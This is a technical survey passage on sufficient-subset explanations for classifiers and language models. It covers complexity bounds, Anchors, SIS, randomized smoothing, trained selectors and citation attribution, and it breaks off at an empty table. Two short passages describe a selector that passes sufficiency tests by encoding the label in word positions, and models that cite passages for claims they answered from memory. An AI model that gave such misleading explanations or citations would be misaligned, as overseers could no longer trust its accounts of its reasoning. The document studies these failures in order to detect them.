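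*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) constructs hard-attention transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. The paper also proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. The construction requires each position to find the most recent earlier match, which lets the transformer check a huge counter. If each position can find only the earliest match, the problem is in NEXPTIME, a class like NP but with solutions that may be exponentially long.

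An explanation of a 25-word sentence usually keeps the length fixed, so there are finitely many texts, and checking them all always settles the question, given enough time. Undecidability would matter only if the replacement set allowed unlimited insertions, and any real model has a maximum input length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that deciding whether an encoder accepts some text of at most n tokens is NP-complete when the running time is measured against n itself.

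### When a weaker guarantee is harder to minimise

If the label only has to stay the same for, say, 70% of replacements, each check can take less computation, but the deletion algorithm may no longer find a subset-minimal answer.

Suppose a classifier has two binary inputs, a and b, and answers "no" only when a is 0 and b is 1. In the case to be explained, both inputs are 1, so it answers "yes". If both vary at random, the answer stays "yes" 75% of the time, so the empty set already meets the 70% requirement. Holding only b fixed lowers the share to 50%, and holding only a fixed raises it to 100%. If the deletion algorithm tests a first, it finds that b alone is not enough and keeps a. It then frees b and returns {a}, even though the empty set was sufficient.

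The algorithm fails because holding another feature can lower the probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares this with global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all inputs. These use the probability that the model gives an input the same label as a random input with the same values for the held features, averaged over all inputs. In the example, the average is 62.5% with nothing held, 75% with either feature held and 100% with both. Holding another feature never lowers this average, because splitting inputs into smaller groups cannot reduce the average agreement within them.

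If the replacements come from a fixed dataset, greedy removal finds a subset-minimal global explanation in polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this for a single prediction by a neural network unless P = NP.

When the features are independent, the average is also supermodular, meaning that the gain from holding a feature never shrinks as more features are held. In the example, holding b adds 12.5 percentage points when nothing else is held and 25 points when a is already held. Bassan, Huang and Katz use this property to show that, for a fixed dataset, adding features greedily gives a global explanation within a constant factor of the smallest size. They rule out any such bound for explanations of single predictions, even if the dataset contains only one example.

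Global explanations are of limited use for text. In a table of loan applications, "income" means the same thing in every row, so it makes sense to ask whether the model relies on it in general. In a text, the features are usually positions, and the third word of one review has little in common with the third word of another. A global explanation also doesn't give the reason for a particular decision.

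### Models that add up separate contributions

A different way to make the problem easier is to change the model. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each free feature can then lower the score by an amount that does not depend on the others. Suppose a positive score is 5 points above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 points. Freeing the first three lowers the score by at most 3.5 points, which keeps it above the threshold, but freeing all four could lower it by 7.5. The smallest sufficient subset therefore contains only the fourth feature.

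In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to bound each feature's worst effect. They narrow the bounds until they can sort the features, then use binary search to find how many they can free. For 100 features, the binary search takes about seven queries to the full model, and the earlier queries involve only small networks with one input each.

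They compared this method with the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets. For breast cancer diagnosis, their explanations averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds, while deletion's averaged about 16 features and took more than 10 minutes. On FICO HELOC, a credit dataset, their explanations were again smaller, at 5.6 features compared with 9.5 for the better of two deletion orders, but they took longer, at 318 seconds compared with 250.

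Additive models cannot represent interactions between features. One that reads words would add a contribution for "not" to one for "good", even when "not" modifies "good". Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow networks that take small groups of features, and prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even with a fixed limit on group size.

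They also identify two ways to keep the number of queries manageable, one of which is to restrict interactions so that the features fall into small separate clusters. On each of nine tabular datasets, the resulting explanations were smaller on average than those from deletion. On German Credit, for example, they contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% for the better deletion order.

The other approach is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency, which must hold even when small networks that share a free feature receive different values for it. Suppose two networks output −2 and 3 when the shared feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can safely vary. Under the stronger requirement, the first network may receive 0 and the second 1, which gives a total of −4, so the feature has to stay fixed. The resulting explanations are always sufficient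 in the ordinary sense but may be larger than necessary. They were the smallest on average on only four of the nine datasets.

Neither approach fits transformers well, because attention lets every token interact with every other. Even a much simpler text model, with one network for each pair of neighbouring words, would have no small clusters, because the overlapping pairs link the whole sentence. The stronger kind of sufficiency would still work for such a model, but the model would miss connections between distant words.

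### Hard problems with easy instances

Worst-case hardness means no fast algorithm works for every network and input. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, and a trained sentiment classifier may be nothing like them. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that their results do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) show a gap between theory and practice for programs in C-RASP, a simple language designed to capture what transformers can compute. No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether there is any text it accepts. Yet their tool learned and checked a program for each of their benchmarks within 300 seconds. The benchmarks were small tasks, such as recognising balanced brackets, and the tool learned the programs from examples rather than extracting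 them from trained transformers. The result is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to check a trained language model.

For some texts, proving that a subset is the smallest takes very little work. Suppose a review has 100 tokens, and changing any one of three particular tokens on its own can flip the label. Every sufficient subset must then contain all three. Finding them takes at most 100 checks, one per token. If one more check proves that the three are sufficient together, they are the smallest sufficient subset.

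Contrastive sets can also limit how much longer an explanation could be than the smallest one. Suppose a search finds five groups of words that don't overlap, and changing the words in any one group can flip the label. Every sufficient subset then needs at least one word from each group, so it has at least five words, and a proved explanation of seven words is at most two words longer than the smallest. No fast method can guarantee such a small gap for every network, but a search can still prove one for a particular text.

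## What do sampled and trained explanations offer when proof is out of reach?

Researchers can test weaker forms of sufficiency on transformers as large as BERT because the tests need only the model's outputs. Anchors and Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) take an existing model and search for a small subset of the input. A newer approach trains the model to select a subset along with each prediction.

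### Baseline and probabilistic sufficiency

Besides worst-case sufficiency, Bassan, Eliav and Gur define the two weaker kinds whose computational hardness they compared. A subset S is baseline-sufficient if the label stays the same when one fixed value, usually a mask token, replaces every omitted word. It is probabilistically sufficient if

Pr[ f(x) = f(v), given that x matches v on S ] ≥ p

where v is the original text, x is a random text from a stated distribution, and p is the required share, such as 0.95. Bassan, Huang and Katz treat the worst-case definition as the case p = 1, which works for text if every allowed replacement has some chance of being drawn. Baseline sufficiency also fits the formula, with a distribution that always draws the mask.

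Suppose we hold only the word "dull" fixed in the earlier review, "a dull and overlong sequel". The word is baseline-sufficient if the model labels the text negative when the other four words are masked. It is probabilistically sufficient if the model labels at least 95% of random fillings of those four positions negative. It can pass both tests and still fail the worst-case one, because the model may label the filling "never dull and always gripping" positive.

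A worst-case proof implies both weaker properties if its replacement set includes the mask and every word the distribution can produce. The weaker properties don't imply each other. For instance, a model might label almost any heavily masked text positive, even though most random words around "dull" give a negative label.

### How Anchors searches

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) build an explanation up from nothing:

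1. Start with the empty set.
2. Form candidates by adding one word to each set still in play.
3. Sample variations of the text that keep a candidate's words, and estimate its precision, the share with the original label. Spend most samples on the candidates that are hard to rank, and keep the best ten.
4. Accept a candidate as an anchor once its precision is above 0.95 with enough confidence.
5. Continue until no candidate could apply to more texts than the best anchor found.

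The statistical guarantee is that, with high probability, the sets kept in each round of step 3 are nearly as precise as the most precise ones available in that round. It doesn't guarantee that the final anchor is the shortest or the most widely applicable.

Anchors helped people predict what a model would do. In a study with 26 participants, some saw one anchor for a system that answers questions about a picture, and others saw a LIME explanation. Both groups then predicted the system's answers to new questions. On two pictures, the anchor group's predictions were right 93% and 99% of the time, compared with 58% and 76% for the LIME group. The anchor group also said "I don't know" more often, which was usually the right response when the anchor did not apply.

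The meaning of an anchor depends on how the software samples. The original paper describes replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the standard software by default instead replaces each word outside the anchor with the token "UNK" with probability 1/2, so about half of those words stay in place.

Anchors can omit a word that the prediction depends on. Suppose a classifier answers "negative" only if a review contains both "dull" and "slow", and the review contains "dull" five times and "slow" once. When "slow" is held fixed, at least one "dull" remains in 31 of 32 samples, so the precision is 97% and the anchor is "slow" alone. Lopardo and colleagues prove that such omissions can happen when a word is repeated often enough.

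The sampling also provides almost no evidence about baseline sufficiency. For a 200-word review and a two-word anchor, the chance that one sample masks all the other words is about 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁹.

### How Sufficient Input Subsets searches

SIS works in the opposite direction, starting from the full text. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) mask one word at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the model's score least, until every word is masked. They then restore words in reverse order until the score is back above the decision threshold. The restored words are the first subset. The method masks them permanently and repeats the search on the remaining words until those no longer support the decision.

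The search continues after the score first falls below the threshold because the score can rise above it again, for example when masking "not" leaves "good" on its own.

Finding one subset of a 200-word text takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs of the model, many of which can run in parallel. The result is baseline-sufficient, and the decision would no longer hold if any one of its words were also masked. A smaller subset may still exist, since masking two words together might preserve the decision even if masking either one alone does not. If the fully masked text already gets the label, SIS returns nothing, which corresponds to the empty explanations of robust models.

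Carter and colleagues used SIS to compare two networks that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews. Some subsets for the convolutional network were just "delicious" or "very nice", which suggests that it distinguished poorly between praise of the aroma and praise of the beer overall. An LSTM more often relied on combinations such as "complex aroma". Subsets that were sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other.

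### What random samples can support

For probabilistic sufficiency, the simplest evidence is a run of random completions without a failure. If at least a share ε of all completions change the label, the chance of drawing N completions and seeing no failure is at most (1 − ε)^N. To push that chance down to α, we need

N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε).

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use this bound to certify explanations of any model. With α = 0.01, which means 99% confidence, and the speed of 1,000 short texts per second assumed earlier, it gives:

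| Claim | Completions needed, all with the same label | Time |
|---|---|---|
| at least 95% keep the label | 90 | 0.1 seconds |
| at least 99% | 459 | 0.5 seconds |
| at least 99.9% | 4,603 | 5 seconds |
| all but one in a billion | 4.6 billion | 53 days |

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the length of the text or the size of the model, which is the main attraction of sampling. If some completions fail, one has to estimate the share that fail instead. A standard bound, which Jin and colleagues also use, requires 1,060 samples to estimate that share to within five percentage points at the same confidence.

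Sampling is likely to miss rare failures. Suppose that one in a billion of the 8 × 10¹⁷ possible completions around "dull" changes the label. That is 800 million texts, yet the chance that 4,603 samples include any of them is about 1 in 217,000. These failures may also be the texts a reader cares about most. Uniform sampling produces almost entirely incoherent text, so it would almost never draw "never dull and always gripping". Sampling from a language model would produce fluent sentences more often, but the 95% would then apply to the texts that model tends to write.

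Searching for a subset weakens the claim further, because every candidate has a chance to pass by luck. Suppose a search tries 1,000 subsets, each of which keeps the label in only 94% of completions. Each has a 0.4% chance of keeping the label in all 90 samples, so about four will pass, and the search will report one of them as "at least 95%, with 99% confidence".

Dividing the 1% error allowance among the 1,000 candidates fixes this, and raises the requirement only from 90 samples to 225 for each. Covering all 33.5 million subsets of a 25-word sentence would take 428 samples for each subset tested. Alternatively, the search can use any number of samples, provided that the final subset is then tested on 90 new ones. But if it fails and the search resumes, the next final test has to count as another attempt.

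Jin and colleagues apply their bounds to a slightly different question, which is how often a prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation is masked and a few of the hidden features are then revealed at random. In one example, a network classified an image as a sea turtle from the explanation alone, but as a "coral reef" when three more patches were revealed. They also tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on tweets, using the top 25% of tokens from several scoring methods. The methods were harder to tell apart on tweets than on images.

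### Giving up a little certainty

An explanation can be much shorter if it is allowed to fail in rare cases. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model answers "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature is 1, a worst-case explanation needs 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if the other 999 are random, they add about 500 on average and almost never less than 250, so the first feature alone keeps the answer at "yes" in more than 99.9999% of cases.

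Finding the smallest subset for an exact threshold such as 95% is still hard, even for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues observe that a bank customer would hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. So under their relaxed guarantee, the algorithm can pick a threshold at random from a narrow band around the requested one, and must find the smallest subset for that threshold.

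The algorithm sorts the features by how much each supports the decision, then uses binary search to find how many of the top ones it must hold fixed. At each step, it estimates the probability from samples. Sampling can't settle a case in which the true probability is almost exactly at the threshold, so the threshold is chosen at random, which makes such a case unlikely. The algorithm also splits its error allowance over the few subsets it tests, so the final claim accounts for all of those tests.

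The running time is polynomial, but with 500 features, a band of ±0.1 and an error parameter of 0.01, the formula requires hundreds of millions of samples per step. The result also covers only linear models with binary features that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sorting step has no counterpart in a transformer, because the effect of each word depends on the other words.

Researchers working on other models usually settle for a locally minimal subset, where removing any single feature drops the probability below the threshold. This is weaker than subset-minimality, since removing a second feature might raise the probability back to the threshold. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that the difference rarely matters for decision trees, where 99.8% of locally minimal explanations in earlier experiments were also subset-minimal. On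 small networks with weights of only 1 and −1, the paper's explanations were a third to two thirds shorter than worst-case ones.

### Randomized smoothing

Samples can also support a worst-case claim, though about a smoothed version of a classifier rather than the original. *Text-CRS* (2023) describes this method, called randomized smoothing, which works with any trained classifier. The smoothed version returns the label the original gives most often when the text is randomly altered. The method then calculates how far the text can change before that majority label could change.

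Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, do this for synonyms. Their smoothed classifier replaces each word at random with one from a list of up to 100 related words. Synonyms have overlapping lists, so swapping a word for its synonym changes the pool of random texts only slightly. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the list of word i and the list of any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. However the words are swapped, no label's share of the votes can change by more than

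1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The majority label is safe if its lead over the next label is more than twice this bound. Suppose it has 90% of the votes and the other label has 10%, a lead of 0.8. If nine words have an overlap of 0.95 and the rest have an overlap of 1, twice the bound is 0.74 and the certificate holds. With ten such words, it is 0.803 and the certificate fails. Many words have an overlap of 1 and don't add to the bound, because all the words in a group of up to 100 connected synonyms share the same list.

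With BERT on IMDB film reviews, this method certified the correct label for 87.35% of reviews, even when any or all of the words could be replaced by synonyms. An ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under attack. Because the votes come from samples, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, such as 1%.

The same argument can certify a sufficient subset. Words that are held fixed drop out of the product. The smallest subset this bound can certify is found by holding the words with the lowest overlaps, adding them until the lead is large enough. But the overlaps come from the synonym lists, not from the model, so two models with the same lead would get the same explanation even if they relied on different words. Smoothing can therefore certify robustness, but it is a poor way to find out which words mattered.

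As Jin and colleagues stress, the guarantee also holds only for the smoothed classifier, not the original. Heavier smoothing gives stronger certificates but blurs real differences between texts. When Ye and colleagues lengthened the lists from 100 words to 1,000, the accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

Other versions use different random changes. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens at random, which gives certificates for edit distance, including insertions. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to large language models by keeping a random selection of words and replacing the others with similar ones. In the basic bound for this kind of smoothing, a label's share of the vote can change by at most the chance that the kept words include a changed one. If each sample keeps 5 of 50 words, that chance is 49% when six words change and 55% when seven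 do. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold only if the change is below 50%, so the bound covers at most six changed words. An explanation that fixes five words would need it to cover changes to the other 45.

CluCERT improves on this by correcting for how well the replacements preserve meaning. It also removes less important words beforehand and discards samples whose meaning seems to have drifted. The certificate then covers this whole filtered procedure, which is even further removed from the language model itself.

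### Training a model to select its own words

Sufficient subset training, the method of Bassan, Eliav and Gur, makes the explanation part of the model's output. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model reads the full text and produces its usual prediction, together with a number between 0 and 1 for each token.
2. Tokens that score at least 0.5 form the selected subset.
3. The model reads the text again with the other tokens replaced, either by masks or by random tokens.
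4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of three losses. One penalises wrong predictions on the full text, another penalises a second prediction that differs from the first, and the last penalises large subsets.

Without the last loss, the model could select the entire input. The weight on that loss determines how much training favors short subsets over reliable ones. The second reading roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but the trained model can then produce an explanation in about a thousandth of a second.

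Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained BERT in this way on IMDB and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the results with Anchors and SIS on ordinarily trained BERT models:

| Texts | Method | Tokens kept | Same label with masks | Same label with random tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 22 |
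| | SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 15 |
| | trained with masks | 29.0% | 98.05% | not reported | 0.001 |
| | trained with random tokens | 49.7% | not reported | 95.7% | 0.001 |
| SNLI | Anchors | 10% | 40.2% | 35.2% | 95 |
| | SIS | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% | 23 |
| | trained with masks | 39% | 95.9% | not reported | 0.001 |
| | trained with random tokens | 53.7% | not reported | 95.4% | 0.001 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. On IMDB, the version trained with masks was barely more reliable than SIS and kept more of the text, so its advantage there was speed. On SNLI, it was far more reliable than SIS but kept three times as many tokens. The SIS figure of 49.3% is odd, since SIS returns only subsets that preserve the decision under its own mask. The test presumably used a different mask or threshold from the search.

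The low scores of Anchors with masks are consistent with how it samples, which leaves many of the other words visible. On IMDB, it did much better with random tokens, which are closer to its objective, and its explanations needed only about two words of a 200-word review.

The versions trained with random tokens kept 49.7% and 53.7% of the tokens, so they may have learned little about which words to drop. In a test on MNIST digits, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that when the penalty on subset size was close to zero, the model kept an arbitrary 50% of the pixels because its scores barely moved from their random starting values.

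The percentages for language are the shares of test examples that passed with masks or random tokens as replacements. None of these results is a proof, because the experiments did not search for the worst replacements. An image version was also trained against an attack that searches for harmful changes, but an attack can miss some. A trained selector could supply candidates for stronger tests.

### When the selected words mislead

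A selector can pass these tests by encoding the label in its choice of words. Suppose a model learns to keep only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. On the second reading, it can infer the label from the visible word's position without understanding the word. The explanation for "a dull and overlong sequel" is then "a". This subset is short and baseline-sufficient, but it doesn't show how the model reached its label on the full text.

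The three losses do not prevent this and may even reward it, since such a code allows very short subsets. In sufficient subset training, the selector and the predictor share their hidden layers, so the selector can use everything the model has computed about the label. In the published examples, the selector keeps words such as "don't" and "off" in a negative review, which looks reasonable, but a few examples can't rule out such a code.

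One check fills the gaps with ordinary words, so that the text no longer reveals which positions the selector chose. A worst-case proof over the whole vocabulary is a stronger check. If "a" in first position guaranteed a negative label, the model would mislabel every positive review of the same length that begins with "a", which an accurate model could not do.

The opposite problem is an explanation that reflects the model but makes no sense to people. In 2018, Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's prediction, a method they called input reduction. The few words left often looked meaningless, but the model's confidence remained high.

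Such a remnant may expose a real fault in the model. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked a system "What animal is featured in this picture?", it answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?", which suggests that the fault was in the system rather than the explanation. In other cases, the strange words may be enough only because the model behaves erratically on heavily reduced text. Putting ordinary words back in the gaps helps to tell these cases apart.

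How sensible the words look is a poor guide to whether they are sufficient for the model's prediction. Carter and colleagues used beer reviews in which a person had marked the sentences about aroma. When their LSTM saw only those sentences, it often no longer gave the high rating it had given the full review.

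## What would a sufficient explanation of generated text be?

For a classifier, a sufficient subset of the input keeps the label the same, but a model that generates text doesn't output a single label. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. To prove that part of a prompt is sufficient, we first have to decide which property of the output must stay the same.

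### Four things that could stay the same

There are four main candidates:

- the next token;
- the whole output under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token;
- the output distribution, meaning the probabilities of all possible outputs, up to a stated distance;
- a checkable property of the output, such as its final answer.

Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 9 red apples and buys 4. How many now?" and the greedy reply is "Anna has 13 apples." The name, the numbers, the colour and the fruit may each change to another of the same kind, "buys" may become "sells", and all other words stay fixed. The model calculates correctly and starts its reply with the person's name. When it samples, one reply in ten mentions the colour, as in "13 red apples".

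| What must stay the same | Smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|
| next token | Anna |
| whole greedy output | Anna, 9, apples, buys, 4 |
| distribution, within 0.05 | Anna, 9, red, apples, buys, 4 |
| final number | 9, buys, 4 |

The distance here is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. Replacing "red" with "green" moves 10% of the probability from one reply to another, so the distance is 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, "red" could vary freely.

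A subset that preserves the whole greedy output also preserves its first token and its final answer. A subset that keeps the distribution within distance δ of the original changes the probability of any property by at most δ. It also preserves the most probable next token if that token's probability exceeds every other token's by more than 2δ.

With a tolerance of zero, the explanation would have to include nearly every word, because changing almost any word shifts some probability slightly. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) suggests that a small tolerance might allow short explanations. It removes one token at a time from prompts found by automatic search and uses KL divergence, another measure of distance, to measure how much the output distribution changes. Usually one token had an outsized effect and most had very little. But removing tokens individually doesn't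 show that all the weak tokens can change together while the output stays within the tolerance.

### Sampling, longer outputs and rewording

If the model samples its output, the same prompt can produce different replies, so even the whole prompt is not sufficient for the output, although for a classifier it always is. One remedy is to use greedy decoding or fix the random numbers. Another is to choose a property of the output and a level τ, such as 90%, and call a subset of the prompt sufficient if the output has the property with probability at least τ for every allowed prompt that keeps the subset. The randomness here comes from sampling the output, whereas in probabilistic sufficiency it comes from the replacements for the rest of the input.

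Each new token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a token can depend on earlier output as well as on the prompt. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, sorts the sentences of an answer by whether they rest on the user's question, retrieved text, earlier sentences or the model's own knowledge. Suppose a model writes "9 + 4 = 13, so the answer is 13". The last number may depend only on the 13 before it. If so, and if we hold the earlier output fixed, the explanation of the last number contains no word of the prompt.

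We can explain generated text in terms of the prompt by letting the model regenerate its output after each change to the prompt, or by combining the explanations of all the output tokens. Suppose each output token has a set of prompt words that guarantees it as long as the earlier output is unchanged. Keeping the union of these sets fixed guarantees the first token, then the second, and so on, so the union is sufficient for the whole greedy output. This argument needs worst-case sufficiency, because if a set is sufficient only when the other words are masked, revealing another word can change the prediction.

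The union can grow quickly. If each output token needs 5 words of a 100-word prompt, chosen independently at random, the sets for 50 tokens together cover about 92% of the prompt. Real sets overlap more than random ones, but a translation depends on nearly every word of its source. The union may also be larger than necessary. If word a and word b are each enough to guarantee the first token, but only b guarantees the second, combining {a} with {b} gives two words where b alone is enough.

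Rewording causes a different problem, because an exact comparison treats "Anna has 13 apples" and "She now has thirteen" as different even though they give the same answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) compares outputs using numerical scores. One score is the average log probability of the original output's tokens, and another comes from a separate model that assesses whether the old output entails the new one. An average can hide a change in the token that matters. If 11 of 12 tokens keep a probability of 0.99 and the number "13" falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the geometric mean is still 0.675. Using a separate model avoids this, but any proof then depends on that model's outputs, including its mistakes. A final number or a test that code must pass is easier to check.

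### Greedy rationales

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, use the next-token definition. For each token the model predicted, they look for the smallest subset of the preceding tokens from which the model still predicts it:

minimise |S| subject to: yₜ is the most probable next token given only the tokens in S.

Finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-hard, so a greedy search builds one instead. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the context token that most raises the probability of yₜ, stopping when yₜ is the top prediction. In the paper's illustration, the word to explain is "bark" and the search has already chosen "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, against 0.13 for "hungry" and 0.04 for "The", so "loud" joins the rationale. The search never removes a word, so an early choice may become redundant and the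 result need not be subset-minimal.

Ordinary language models handle gaps in a text badly. When GPT-2 is given only the word "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction is another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on texts with randomly chosen words missing, aiming to make its prediction from a partial text match the average prediction over all the likely ways to fill the gaps. The fine-tuning did not hurt its predictions on full texts.

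The guarantee is therefore an average over fillings. If three fillings are equally likely and give yₜ probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the average is 0.6. The rationale passes even though the model would write something else after the third filling.

To test the rationales, Vafa and colleagues wrote prompts that each included an irrelevant sentence. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, has a dream and stays in the capital, which GPT-2 names as Tokyo. Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 for the best of six methods based on gradients or attention. On 40 examples small enough for an exhaustive search, greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times the smallest possible size. All of them contained the word that determined the answer, such as "Japan", but only 43% included no words from the irrelevant sentence, compared with at most 13% for the other methods.

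People also picked the words needed to guess the last word of each of 107 story passages. Greedy rationales matched their choices best, but only moderately, with an F1 score of 0.35 against 0.28 for the next best method (1 is perfect agreement).

One translation test joined two unrelated German sentences, and likewise their English translations, so a rationale for a word in one sentence pair should never include words from the other. Greedy rationales contained 0.12 wrong source words on average, compared with 0.40 for the best alternative method. However, 9% of greedy rationales contained at least one wrong source word, compared with 6% for that alternative.

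### Parts of a prompt and retrieved documents

Newer work tests larger pieces of text. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shorten a worked example that shows a model how to turn programming instructions into logical formulas. The model must still produce equivalent formulas for two test inputs. They use delta debugging, a technique for shrinking inputs that make software fail. It cuts the text into pieces and tests each piece alone, then the text with each piece removed in turn. If a shorter version works, the search continues from that version; otherwise, it cuts the text into smaller pieces.

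Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and two sampling temperatures, this removed an average of 65% of the example's 1,749 characters, with a range of 38% to 87%. Larger models generally needed less of the text. Because outputs can vary between runs, the method accepts a shorter version only if it works twice. This is a weak test, since a prompt that works 80% of the time passes it 64% of the time. In ten further runs, the shortened prompts matched the original results every time for four of the six models at temperature 0 and for three at temperature 0.5.

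A prompt that is sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for another. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each model at temperature 0 on the five prompts shortened for the other models. Eight of the 30 combinations produced no usable output.

Other researchers ask which documents an answer came from. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model often cites them. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation E for a statement r in a context C by two differences:

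- necessity: log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- sufficiency: log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The reward is their sum, log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E). Choosing the best of up to ten candidate citations by this reward and training the model on such choices raised the model's citation F1 score from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o graded whether the cited text supports the statement, not whether the model used it.

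The sum can also be higher for a less sufficient citation. Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.8 with the full context. Citation A alone keeps it at 0.8, and removing A lowers it to 0.01, so A's reward is ln 80 ≈ 4.4. Citation B alone gives only 0.2, but removing B lowers the probability to 0.001, so B's reward is ln 200 ≈ 5.3.

The question is harder because a model can answer from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the model the same thing again. If the model repeated the original value, it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims, depending on the model. In the four largest of the six models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

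Abbas and colleagues then checked whether existing scores could identify these claims without editing the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the sufficiency score averaged 0.67 and the necessity score 0.59. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages did better, at 0.79, but they consider even this too inaccurate to act on.

Whether a set of passages is a sufficient explanation depends partly on what may replace the passages outside it. If a model remembers a fact, deleting every passage may leave its answer unchanged, so the empty set is sufficient under deletion. The same model may still follow a passage that contradicts its memory. Of 220 claims that a 7-billion-parameter model could produce without any passages, 191 changed to a false value when the passage was edited to state that value. For those 191 claims, a sufficient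 explanation must include the passage if false values are allowed as replacements.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2026) train models to rely on retrieved evidence. Their method adapts interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover that may be dishonest. Arthur is the language model, which answers a question from a retrieved passage. Merlin hides parts of the passage so that the rest supports the correct answer, and Morgana hides parts to make Arthur answer wrongly. Arthur doesn't know which of them prepared the passage, and may reply "Reject" if the evidence is missing.

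Both provers are automatic procedures that know the correct answer. One training step works as follows:

1. Block Arthur's attention to one sentence or token at a time, leaving the rest of the passage in place, and record the probabilities of the correct answer and of "Reject".
2. For Merlin's version, hide the 60% of units whose individual removal leaves the correct answer most probable.
3. For Morgana's version, hide the 60% whose individual removal makes a wrong answer most probable.
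4. Train Arthur on the original passage and both altered versions. The target is the correct answer, except that "Reject" counts equally for Morgana's version, which may or may not still contain the evidence.

The text that Merlin leaves visible is a candidate sufficient subset. The procedure needs only one run per unit, but it can miss sentences that matter only in combination.

Two error rates determine the guarantee. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the correct answer with Merlin's version. The soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana gets a wrong answer out of him. The theory, which Wäldchen and colleagues developed for classifiers, bounds the average precision of Merlin's selections, meaning how reliably the selected features indicate the correct class:

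precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

This gives a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally common classes, the bound is 1 − H(precision) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If both errors are 10%, precision is at least 80% and the selected text carries at least 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. For open-ended answers, Deiseroth and colleagues use two classes, the correct answer and everything else.

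The short formula assumes that the classes are balanced, that Morgana is at least as good as Merlin at finding persuasive features, and that features are spread fairly evenly between the classes. In the full formula, ε_s is multiplied by κ/α, where κ measures how unevenly features are spread between the classes and α measures Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that both are close to 1 for retrieved text. If κ/α were 3, the bound in the example would fall from 0.28 to 0.07 bits. A better search than Morgana's might also fool Arthur at a higher rate than the measured ε_s.

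They trained three small models on three question-answering datasets. The table gives soundness, the share of cases in which Morgana failed to get a wrong answer, among questions that Arthur answered correctly with the full passage:

| Dataset | Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Merlin-Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
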